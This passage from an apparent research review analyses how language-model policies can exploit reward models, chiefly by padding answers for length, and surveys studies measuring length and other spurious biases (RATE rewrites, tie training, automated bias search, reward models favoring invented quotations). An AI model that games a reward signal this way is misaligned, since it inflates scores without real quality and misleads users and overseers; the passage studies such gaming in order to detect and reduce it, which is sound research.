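Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can't make the policy learn new habits. Comparing it with reinforcement learning is therefore a natural way to look for padding. If reinforcement learning raises the score in a way that best-of-n can't, its answers should be worse than best-of-n's at the same proxy reward.

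Gao and colleagues published a comparison of this kind. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked quality by the gold score. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

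The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same amount of optimisation. This isn't specific evidence of padding, even though padding takes twice as much KL divergence as reweighting in the length model, because a policy can also drift in ways unrelated to reward, as Gao and colleagues point out.

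Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when one plots the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later peaks at a higher gold score. If the policy were learning tricks like padding, one would expect the early gap but a lower peak. The comparison therefore gives no clear sign that reinforcement learning exploits the proxy in a way that selection can't.

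The similar curves don't show that premise 4 is false. The gold model may also favor length, in which case padding would raise both scores and the comparison would miss it. The curves also average over many prompts. If a policy's answers to each prompt are about equally informative, best-of-n will also fail to improve them, so similar curves could mean that both methods are failing in the same way.

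One question from the experiment shows that selection alone can lead to a much worse answer. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water, and the policy was the same throughout. Out of 10 answers, a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a tornado highest, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions are noisier than the averages. With 30,000 samples, the winning answer (a pothole) had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

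### What should count as an intervention

A defender of premise 4 might answer the objection by counting all training as intervention, since developers change the weights and the new weights cause the new answers. But this makes the premise empty, because every kind of training then satisfies it, even the case in the first row of the table, where quality rises exactly as much as the proxy reward predicts.

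The opposite reading, which counts any reweighting of existing responses as selection, is just as unhelpful. Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which states that the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. (This assumes that a given response's trait doesn't change, which is true of length.) The equation holds for any update that gives no probability to responses that had none before, including padding. In the length model, padding by two units multiplies each response's probability by exp(2e − 2), while the exact optimum multiplies it by exp(L − 1). Both policies give only responses that the reference policy could have given. But the optimum's factor depends only on the score, while the padding factor favors wordiness over informativeness at the same score.

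We also can't always tell from a policy's answers whether it intervened on a feature or only selected for it. In the length model with v = 1, a policy that adds one unit of information and one unit of padding to every answer has exactly the same distribution as the reweighted policy. No test of their outputs could tell the two apart, even though only the first intervenes.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, instead distinguish improvement from gaming by results. They study people who change their behaviour in response to a decision rule, such as job applicants who learn that a company's software counts open-source contributions. They treat every such change as an intervention. The rule encourages improvement if these changes raise the mean of the quality it should measure, and gaming otherwise. If skill leads programmers to contribute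 more but contributing doesn't make them more skilled, applicants who contribute more in response to the rule are gaming it.

A rule that uses only a non-causal feature can still improve quality. In one of their examples, a feature X raises quality, quality raises a second feature Z, and the rule uses only Z. If changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone, people will raise X as well, which improves quality.

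The KL penalty has the same role in the length model as this cost. Suppose training can raise mean informativeness by a and the mean of e by b. With β = 0.5 and v = 1 it maximises

(a + b)/2 − (a² + b²)/4,

and the best choice is a = b = 1. The reward model looks only at length, but the cheapest way to get longer answers is partly to make them more informative. For other values of v, the term a² becomes a²/v. The less informativeness varies among the reference policy's answers, the more it costs to raise, and the best choice of a shrinks to v. At v = 0 only wordiness is left.

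By this standard, padding is always gaming, while reweighting is improvement when v = 1 and gaming when v = 0. That matches what a developer cares about better than the distinction between selection and intervention does. But the standard is coarse, because it counts reweighting with v = 1/4 as improvement even though the policy achieves only 40 percent of the gain that the proxy reward predicts. It also doesn't establish whether the failure is causal Goodhart, which is the purpose of premise 4.

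A more useful version of premise 4 is that, for the same prompt and proxy reward, the trained policy's answers are worse than the reference policy's. Padding produces this difference, but exact reweighting can't. To test for it, a developer could match the trained policy's answers with best-of-n answers to the same prompt that have about the same score, then grade their quality using readers or an answer key. The developer could also use the reference policy's answers to measure how much quality rises with the score within a single prompt. If it hardly rises, optimisation will do little to improve quality, whether or not the policy learns to pad.

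## Why surface features go along with preference in the training data

According to premise 1, a surface feature goes along with preference because a common cause, such as informativeness, produces both. But labellers might choose longer answers for other reasons, and a reward model trained on their choices could favor length in every case.

### Four sources of the correlation

Suppose labellers compare many pairs of answers about bread and choose the longer one 65 percent of the time. One explanation is that the longer answers contained more facts, as in premise 1.

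Another explanation is that a better model wrote the longer answers. Preference pairs often contain answers from two different models, and if the stronger model is also wordier, length will correlate with quality even if the extra words add nothing. Authorship is also a common cause of length and quality, so premise 1 would still be true. The remedy would be different, though, because a developer could remove this correlation by comparing only answers from the same model.

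Labellers may also simply like long answers. Then length itself wins the votes, no common cause is necessary, and premise 1 is false.

Finally, the correlation could be an accident of the sample. This is very unlikely for length in a large dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, if length had no relation to preference, there is about a 95 percent chance that the longer answer would win between 49.7 and 50.3 percent of the time. Chance matters more for rare features. If a word appears in only one of the two answers in 25 pairs, and labellers don't care about it, there is still about a 2 percent chance that they choose the answer containing it at least 18 times. Among a thousand such words, about 20 would be favoured this often by chance.

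All four explanations involve something that differs between the two answers in a pair. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, emphasise context instead. One of their datasets takes its labels from votes in 18 Reddit communities, whose norms influence the questions, the answers and the votes. Context can make longer answers more popular in one community than in another, but both answers in a pair come from the same community, so context alone can't explain why the longer one wins. If length and votes are unrelated within every community, they are also unrelated in the pooled pairs, provided the order of the two answers is random.

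### Length as a carrier of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence that informativeness is the source of the correlation, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate by its conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

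Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer questions in several different ways, then had it compare these answers with its ordinary ones. Detailed answers beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones. But when they pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row, the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost most of their comparisons. They conclude that length affects the win rate mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information.

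Asking for better answers can have a large effect. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for comparing chatbots, a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 70 percent. This increase combines the effects of information and desirability, so it doesn't measure either one alone.

The tripled answers show that extra length isn't enough to win. The judge may still mildly favor long answers, because the repetition is a glaring flaw that could easily outweigh such a preference. The padded bread answer has no such flaw and might still beat the plain one.

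Another problem is that the judge was a language model. In one example from the paper, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose the longer of two answers while people chose the shorter. So the paper is fairly good evidence for premise 1 when an AI system labels the data, but weaker evidence when people do.

### What users' votes show

For human preferences, the largest body of evidence comes from sites where people compare chatbots. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. The usual Bradley–Terry analysis gives each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from the difference in strengths. LMSYS added terms for style:

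P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, divided by their total and then normalised. Each γ measures how strongly that feature predicts votes between equally strong chatbots. The value of γ was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. An advantage of one normalised unit in length therefore corresponds to winning about 56 percent of votes between such chatbots, and the same advantage in lists corresponds to about 51 percent.

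When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Most of the apparent appeal of lists in these votes therefore went along with length. Leaving out formatting instead raised the coefficient for length only slightly, from 0.249 to 0.267.

The regression estimates a separate strength for each chatbot, so the length coefficient can't arise merely because stronger chatbots write longer answers on average. Something else must link length to votes, at least on Arena.

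Authorship and style are still closely related. With the style terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. So better chatbots don't always have showier styles. The correlation between style and preference due to authorship could be positive or negative, depending on which models wrote the answers in a dataset.

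More recent votes show a similar preference for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard in which users of a chat application occasionally compare two answers mid-conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other (a token is a word or part of one) won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent (ties were also possible). These are raw win rates, so they reflect all the sources of the correlation between length and preference.

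Scale AI also ran regressions with style terms. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, from first place to fourth. Adjusting for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. o3 often returned plain text, so in this dataset a lack of formatting partly indicated which model had written the answer.

Strangely, users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that some unmeasured factor could be responsible. People probably don't enjoy waiting, yet loading time had a positive coefficient in the regression, so a positive coefficient for length is weak evidence that people enjoy reading more words.

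### Why regression cannot separate the sources

We can state the problem exactly using the length model, in which length is informativeness plus an independent remainder (L = I + e) and both parts have variance 1. Let ΔL be the first answer's length minus the second's.

In one version of the model, labellers always choose the more informative answer. Given ΔL, the difference in informativeness is normally distributed with mean ΔL/2 and variance 1. The first answer therefore wins with probability Φ(ΔL/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

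In another version, labellers care only about length but judge it imperfectly. They choose the first answer whenever ΔL/2 plus noise with variance 1 is above zero, so the first answer again wins with probability Φ(ΔL/2).

Lengths and choices have the same joint distribution in both versions, so no analysis of lengths and choices can distinguish the two versions, however much data one has. The same is true of authorship, because the calculation doesn't change if I stands for the skill of the model that wrote the answer.

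But the two versions differ when someone edits an answer. Suppose we pad an answer by two units and ask labellers to compare it with the original. Labellers who care only about informativeness will be indifferent and choose the padded answer half the time, while those who care only about length will choose it 84 percent of the time, since Φ(1) is about 0.84.

Even if labellers ignore length, it keeps a positive coefficient when the regression includes a measure of informativeness, unless that measure is perfect. This happens in the earlier estimate (L + C)/3, where C measures informativeness with an error as large as e.

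Le and colleagues' method has this limitation too. They estimate what labellers would choose if someone set the prompt and the answers directly, by averaging over a recorded variable such as the Reddit community. This works only if the dataset records every common cause, and an answer's informativeness is harder to record than a community's name.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that something unmeasured could raise both length and quality. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better. Arena gives a similar warning about its later analysis, which adjusts for positive sentiment.

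Researchers disagree about what an adjustment for length means. LMSYS calls length a confounder, while *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which uses a similar regression to predict an AI judge's preferences, calls it a mediator. "Mediator" seems more accurate, because the chatbot determines the length, which may then influence the vote. A confounder would have to influence which chatbot wrote the answer. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the chatbot's real effect. If a chatbot's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the adjustment removes some of the credit for that information.

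### How a correlation becomes a weight

A reward model can learn to rely on length whatever the reason length correlates with preference. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens, mainly for DPO. It divides the features of a response into causal features, which determine the response's true value, and spurious ones. For simplicity, suppose there is one causal feature, c, and one spurious feature, s.

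They make three main assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Training can change the weights but not the features.
- Changing s while holding c fixed does not change anyone's preference.
- The trained policy stays close enough to the reference policy that its implied preferences are never very strong. A straight line then approximates the logistic function well.

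For each pair, let Δc and Δs be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Let μ_c and μ_s be the averages of these differences, S_cc and S_ss the averages of their squares, and S_cs the average of their product. If s is length, μ_s is how much longer the chosen responses are on average, and S_cs shows whether differences in length go along with differences in the causal feature.

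Under the log-linear assumption, DPO becomes a logistic regression on the feature differences. Let w_c and w_s be the amounts by which training changes the two weights, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives two equations:

S_cc w_c + S_cs w_s = 2μ_c/β,

S_cs w_c + S_ss w_s = 2μ_s/β.

Solving them for the spurious weight gives

w_s = (2/β) × (S_cc μ_s − S_cs μ_c) / (S_cc S_ss − S_cs²).

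Two terms in the numerator can put weight on a surface feature such as length. Moya and colleagues call the term with μ_s "mean spurious bias". If chosen responses are longer on average, this term raises the weight on length, even if length is unrelated to the causal feature. They call the term with S_cs "correlation leakage". It can produce a nonzero weight even if chosen and rejected responses have the same average length.

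Leakage can also lower the feature's weight. Suppose labellers favor informative responses, which tend to be longer, yet chosen responses are not longer than rejected ones on average. The regression will then give length a negative weight.

The theorem states that w_s is "generically" nonzero if either μ_s or S_cs is nonzero, meaning it is zero only if the two terms happen to cancel exactly. Moya and colleagues extend the result to reward models whose score is a weighted sum of features, because fitting such a model is the same regression with β = 1 and a reference weight of zero.

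### When the two channels cancel

The word "generically" allows for an important exception. Suppose labellers in the length model follow Bradley–Terry with a score of k times informativeness, where k is small. For random pairs, S_cc = 2, S_cs = 2 and S_ss = 4, while μ_c and μ_s are both approximately k. The numerator is 2k − 2k = 0. The model observes informativeness perfectly, so it gives length no weight, even though chosen responses are longer on average and length correlates with informativeness.

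Now suppose the model is given the imperfect measurement C instead of informativeness. The error doubles S_cc to 4 and leaves the other quantities unchanged. The numerator becomes 4k − 2k = 2k and the denominator becomes 16 − 4 = 12, so length and C each get a weight of k/(3β), the same equal split as in (L + C)/3.

So a correlation doesn't always lead to reliance, even in this simple setting. It does if the model can't fully observe what labellers respond to, which is surely the normal situation for a reward model judging informativeness or correctness. It can also lead to reliance if labellers' choices don't follow the assumed formula, or if training stops early. At the start of training, the spurious weight moves in the direction of μ_s, before the leakage term can cancel it.

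More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The averages in the formula describe the process that generates the pairs, and a larger sample only estimates them more accurately. This removes accidental correlations but not those the process itself produces. In one experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on pairs in which spurious features went along with quality, then tested it on pairs with the relation reversed. Its accuracy was about 25 percent, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't help. The causal features in this experiment were noisy functions of a hidden quality variable, so the network was in the same position as the model that sees only C.

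This reliance becomes harmful when the feature stops going along with quality, as length does when a policy learns to pad.

The formula also doesn't show where the correlation came from, because μ_s rises whether labellers like length or length and preference share a common cause. Moya and colleagues mention labellers who prefer the longer of two equally good responses as an example of how spurious features arise. Such a preference conflicts with their second assumption, but the algebra works the same way.

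### Choosing a hotel for the wrong reasons

Moya and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. They used DPO to train it to choose the better of two hotels for a user. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Each hotel's description also included seven irrelevant details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby.

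In the 5,000 training pairs, better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and so on, with a correlation strength of 0.99. The label always went to the hotel with the higher value. The correlation therefore came from a common cause, as premise 1 requires.

The trained model chose correctly in 92 percent of new pairs of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 74 percent when the irrelevant details had no relation to value, and to 64 percent when the relation was reversed. The labels never depended on lobby size, but the model had learned to use such details.

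An accuracy of 64 percent is still well above chance, which suggests that the model relied more on the relevant features than on the irrelevant ones. The correlation was also so strong that the two kinds of feature were almost interchangeable in training. Length is unlikely to track quality nearly as closely in real preference data, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how large the effect is for chatbots.

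### Training on ties

The formula suggests a remedy, which Moya and colleagues call tie training. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in their spurious features. The developer picks the "chosen" response at random and adds the pair to the training data. Ties add nothing to μ_s on average because their labels are random, and nothing to S_cs because their causal features are equal. They do add to S_ss, which penalizes the model for putting weight on s.

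How much this helps depends on the number of ties and how much their spurious features differ. If ties make up 30 percent of the data and their spurious differences have five times the usual variance, the theory predicts the spurious weight will fall to about a third of its previous size or less.

In the hotel experiment, the researchers used ties for 30 percent of the training data, each pairing a hotel that had the best irrelevant details with one that had the worst. Accuracy stayed at 92 percent on ordinary pairs, but rose from 74 to 83 percent when the details had no relation to value and from 64 to 87 percent when the relation was reversed. With the same number of ties but without this deliberate contrast, accuracy in the reversed test reached only 77 percent, so the improvement wasn't just due to more data.

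Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, tested ties on a surface feature of chatbot answers, the number of emojis. They took pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, always labelled the safe one as better, and usually added more emojis to it. To make ties, they paired the safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. After training with 500 randomly chosen ties, the model preferred the safe answer in 59 percent of test pairs where the unsafe one usually had more emojis. With the 500 ties on which the original model's preference was strongest, it preferred the safe answer in 68 percent. They leave natural preference data for future work.

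One difficulty with natural data is deciding which answers are equally good. If a developer asks labellers who like length, they will call two answers equal when the shorter one has enough extra information to make up for its brevity. Training the model to be indifferent between those answers would teach it the labellers' trade-off between length and information, and so preserve its preference for length. To use such ties safely, the developer would first need to know whether labellers like length for its own sake, which the votes from Arena and Scale AI can't establish. In the hotel and emoji tasks, the researchers know the source of the correlation because they created it.

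## Measuring whether a reward model responds to the feature itself

Past votes can't show how people would have voted if someone had padded the answers. A reward model is easier to test, because a researcher can edit a response, score it again and compare the two scores as often as the budget allows. If premise 2 of the causal account is true, adding a feature while changing nothing else will raise the score, but it is hard to add a feature without changing something else.

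### Why a correlation between score and length is not enough

The quickest check is to score existing responses and plot the scores against length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* does this with answers to maths questions, averaging scores within length bands, and treats the result as a measure of the reward model's sensitivity to length. But scores can rise with length even if length doesn't affect them.

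Take the length model again, where L = I + e and C is a noisy measurement of informativeness. Here are three reward models for that world:

| What the reward model uses | Score | Mean score at length L | Gain from one unit of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | L/2 | L/2 | 1/2 |
| Length and the noisy measurement | (L + C)/3 | L/2 | 1/3 |
| Informativeness itself | I | L/2 | 0 |

A plot of mean score against length would show the same line for all three, but padding raises the score by half a point per unit of length under the first and not at all under the last.

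With real reward models, the correlation between length and score can even have the opposite sign to the effect of lengthening a response. Fein and colleagues used five reward models to score the responses in RewardBench2, a standard test set for reward models. All five tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for an older model built on the language model DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four newer ones. But when the researchers lengthened correct maths answers, the four newer models became less likely to rank them above wrong answers.

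Such a correlation can come partly from differences between prompts, since some prompts may get answers that are both longer and higher-scoring. When Fein and colleagues pooled the answers to all prompts from AlpacaEval, the correlation had an average size of 0.32, but among 64 answers to the same prompt it was only 0.10.

The covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues derived implies that the correlation within a prompt is still a good guide to whether best-of-n will pick longer answers. But the correlation doesn't show whether a policy would gain by padding its answers.

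### The average treatment effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, state what one should measure instead. Let W be 1 if a response has some attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. Let X be the prompt, Y(1) a version of the response with the attribute, and Y(0) a version without it that is identical in every other way. The average treatment effect of the attribute on the reward R is

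ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

The naive alternative compares different responses that happen to have or lack the attribute:

E[R(X, Y) | W = 1] − E[R(X, Y) | W = 0].

The naive difference includes the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups. For example, if the short answers in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to reward length.

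One can also average the treatment effect over only the long responses or only the short ones. The first average measures how much reward long responses would lose by becoming short, and the second measures how much short responses would gain by becoming long. Reber and colleagues find that the two can differ substantially. The gain for short responses matters more for exploitation, at least if the policy starts out writing short answers.

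The obstacle is that a dataset contains only one version of each response, so someone has to write the other.

### Rewriting a response twice

Language models can easily write the missing versions, but they tend to change other things as well. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to alter one attribute of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos too. Comparing the original with the rewrite then measures the combined effect of the attribute and the corrections.

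Their method, RATE, deals with this by rewriting everything twice:

1. Ask a language model to flip the attribute and change nothing else, so that a short answer becomes long or a long one short.
2. Ask it to flip the attribute back.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
4. Average these differences over the dataset.

The original's score isn't used. Both texts in each comparison have been through the language model, so if it always corrects typos, neither has any.

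In an invented example, a reward model gives a short answer without typos 1.0, adds 0.2 if the answer is long, and subtracts 0.6 if it has typos. Half of the dataset is short answers with typos, and the other half is long answers without them.

| Original | Score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with typos | 0.4 | 1.2 (long, clean) | 1.0 (short, clean) |
| Long, clean | 1.2 | 1.0 (short, clean) | 1.2 (long, clean) |

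The naive method compares the originals and gives an effect of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 0.8 for the short answer and 0.2 for the long one, or 0.5 on average. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the true effect, 0.2, in both rows.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two main assumptions. The first is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the language model is as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one. The second is that the reward is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the attribute and on whatever rewriting never alters, and the other depends on the features that rewriting may alter by accident. In the example, typos would then lower the reward by 0.6 whether the answer is long or short.

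Either assumption could fail. Suppose the language model adds a useful illustration worth 0.3 points whenever it lengthens an answer, and deletes it when it shortens the answer again. The long version then scores 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5 and the short one 1.0, so RATE estimates the effect of length as 0.5 instead of 0.2. Or suppose the reward model scores longer answers higher only when the text is clean. Lengthening an answer with typos would then not raise its score, but RATE would still estimate an effect of 0.2 because it compares only cleaned versions.

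The authors present the theorem as a proof that the method can work, and don't suggest that real rewrites necessarily satisfy its assumptions. Experiments are needed to test whether real rewrites satisfy them closely enough.

### Tests in which the right answer is known

The first experiment measures the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a public reward model, FsfairX. One garbled review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant also corrected the spelling and raised the score to −5.6. The score stayed there when GPT-4o restored the initial vowel. As the share of misspelled words grew, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

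The second experiment tests the effect of length, using a classifier in place of a reward model. The classifier scores how positive a text is, which shouldn't depend on length. The researchers resampled film reviews so that long reviews made up a growing share of the positive ones, rising in steps from 50 to 100 percent, and a shrinking share of the negative ones, falling from 50 percent to zero. The naive estimate of the effect of length grew with this artificial correlation. Estimates from a single rewrite were near zero but drifted downward, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero throughout.

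A method that always returned zero would pass both tests. But a third experiment used helpfulness, an attribute that should raise a reward model's score. As the researchers tied helpfulness more closely to complexity, RATE's estimate stayed roughly constant, while the naive estimate increased.

These are good tests of whether RATE is unaffected by correlations in the dataset, but weaker tests of its first assumption for length. If GPT-4o added facts whenever it lengthened a review, a sentiment classifier's score would hardly change, but a reward model's might.

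### The length effect in leading reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied both methods to several of the best public reward models of the time. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

The company NCSOFT trained a reward model to correct several suspected biases of FsfairX, including length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have begun to penalise complex answers.

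The paper includes eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations written for Reddit, with their scores from another reward model, ArmoRM. The longer version scored higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its first rewrite, by 0.019 on average. It scored higher in only five of the eight comparisons between the two rewrites, and the average difference was 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to estimate an effect, but they show how rewriting twice can shrink the estimate. An answer about shooter games, typed without capital letters, rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it and still scored 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain came from something other than length.

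It may not all have come from polish, though. Another answer listed the advantages of solid-state drives in a few words each. The longer version explained the first advantage, and the shortened version kept an explanation of it. Added content cancels out, as RATE requires, only if it survives the second rewrite.

RATE's estimate also depends on how much the rewrites change an answer's length, which the instruction to make it "longer" or "shorter" did not specify. If the two rewrites are closer in length than the long and short originals, RATE will find a smaller effect than the naive method partly because it compares a smaller difference in length.

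### Lengthening correct answers to maths questions

Fein and colleagues instead held correctness fixed. For each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct try 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. The same model then rewrote the correct answer to be at least two to three times longer, adding explanation, context and detail in each step. The correct answers averaged 171 words before rewriting and 477 after, while the incorrect ones averaged 184.

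A good reward model should prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one whether or not it is wordy. This is how often each model did so:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred | Verbose correct answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

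DeBERTa shows the classic length bias. It can't tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually picks the right answer when it is much longer. The other four models were 7.5 to 25 percentage points less likely to pick a correct answer when it was lengthened. The developers of these newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for wordy answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

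This experiment rewrites each answer only once, so by RATE's logic some of the change could be a side effect of rewriting. An 8-billion-parameter model that triples the length of a calculation may introduce a mistake or a confusing step, which should lower the reward. One could check this by having the model condense the verbose answers again and scoring the results. This side effect probably doesn't explain DeBERTa's jump, because a model that performs at chance on the original pairs is unlikely to be rewarding better mathematics.

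### Why both results can be right

RATE suggests that length has a smaller effect than people thought, while Fein and colleagues' maths experiment suggests that the effect is substantial and often negative. These findings don't conflict, because Reber and colleagues don't claim that the effect is zero. Their main point is that correlation is a poor guide to the effect, and Fein and colleagues' data strongly support this. In four of their five reward models, score and length are positively correlated on RewardBench2, but lengthening a correct maths answer lowers its score.

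The studies also tested different reward models on different texts. Readers may welcome elaboration in a Reddit explanation but find it tedious in a worked sum, and a reward model could have learned both preferences. For the edits, one group asked for a longer text with nothing else changed, while the other asked for more explanation and context. RATE estimates an average change in score, whereas the maths experiment counts how often a correct answer beats a particular wrong one, so a modest change in score could have a large effect on that count if many of the paired answers had close scores.

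For premise 2, the combined evidence does not justify assuming that a current reward model rewards length. DeBERTa satisfies the premise, at least on maths, but the four newer models contradict it there. If a policy trained against one of those four still wrote longer and longer solutions, the causal account would be the wrong explanation.

### Searching for biases automatically

Both studies begin with a feature that someone already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose the features instead. They gave a language model several responses to the same prompt, with their scores, and asked what the high-scoring ones had in common. They then tested each proposed feature on counterfactual pairs, kept the most promising, asked for variations on those, and repeated the process.

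They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's average score but makes the response lose more often than it wins when the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges it. The second condition matters because a reward model should respond to features that improve an answer. But this condition depends on how good the judge is, and it doesn't show whether people would agree.

The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above). As a check, Wang and colleagues first tested seven kinds of formatting on 512 varied prompts, telling the rewriters to preserve length, content and all other formatting. The reward model favored only bold type. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, however, it also strongly favored lists. Premise 2 can therefore be true of lists for one kind of prompt without being true of them for prompts in general.

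The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, of which 10 held up for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words instead of one. The search reached it from a single response that contained a typo. It first proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward model's score, then doubled words, which lowered it more, and then extra spacing, which raised it. The tripled spaces raised the score by 0.41 on average in that round, while the judge preferred them only 3 percent of the time.

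On questions about events that never happened, the search showed that the reward model favored invented quotations from officials. The researchers therefore tested invented details more generally. Adding them raised the score by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 16 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues mostly compare an original with a single rewrite, the method that failed the typo test. To guard against this, they instruct the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone and use three rewriters from different companies, reasoning that an effect common to several is probably due to the feature. Using three would not remove a habit that they all share. Some features also can't be added without making the answer longer. One candidate bias was suggesting a mental health professional to a distressed user, which in one of the printed examples turns a five-word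 refusal into an 18-word answer. If the score rises, either the advice or the extra length could explain it.

In RewardExplainer, He and colleagues used edits that add the feature and edits that remove it, which gives some protection against side effects. If the rewriter always polishes the text, this helps a proposal pass when the edit adds the feature but makes it harder to pass when the edit removes it.

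Most of GPT-4o's proposed explanations failed at least one of the two tests, so the researchers used such results to train smaller language models to prefer explanations that passed both. The trained models' explanations passed both tests 38 to 48 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4o's on every reward model. About a quarter would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random, so even the best explanations of why a reward model preferred one response are still often wrong.

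### Length has no single effect

A deeper objection to all of these measurements is that nobody can change the length of an answer and nothing else. A longer answer must either contain more information or be less dense. Reber and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make an answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which is strictly impossible, so what else changes depends on the model.

This decision can reverse the sign of the measured effect. Suppose a reward model's score is the number of facts in an answer plus 50 times the number of facts per word. An answer with four facts in 100 words scores 4 + 2 = 6. Padding it to 200 words lowers the score to 4 + 1 = 5, while doubling the length with four more facts raises it to 8 + 2 = 10. The effect of 100 extra words is therefore −1 if the number of facts is held fixed and +4 if it doubles with length. We also can't tell whether padding lowers the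 score because the answer is longer or because it has fewer facts per word, since these are the same change when the number of facts is fixed.

He and colleagues give more realistic examples. From 50 pairs of responses, they identified six habits that one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, seemed to reward without good reason. At least three of these habits make an answer longer. They illustrate each by rewriting the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy", a reply to someone asking how well an updated model will perform. Padding repeats the point in other words. Mirroring the context restates the 68 percent accuracy the user mentioned. Broadening the scope brings in precision and recall, which the user hadn't asked about. A reward model could easily reward one of these and penalize another. Similarly, the AI judge in Hu and colleagues' experiments favored added detail but not repetition.

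Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable in causal inference, and that changing the wording of a rewrite instruction changes the attribute being measured. They advise making the instruction precise and reading the results. This seems right, but it means a figure for "the effect of length" is incomplete without a description of how the rewrites lengthened the text. Formatting is less of a problem, because one can bold text without adding words.

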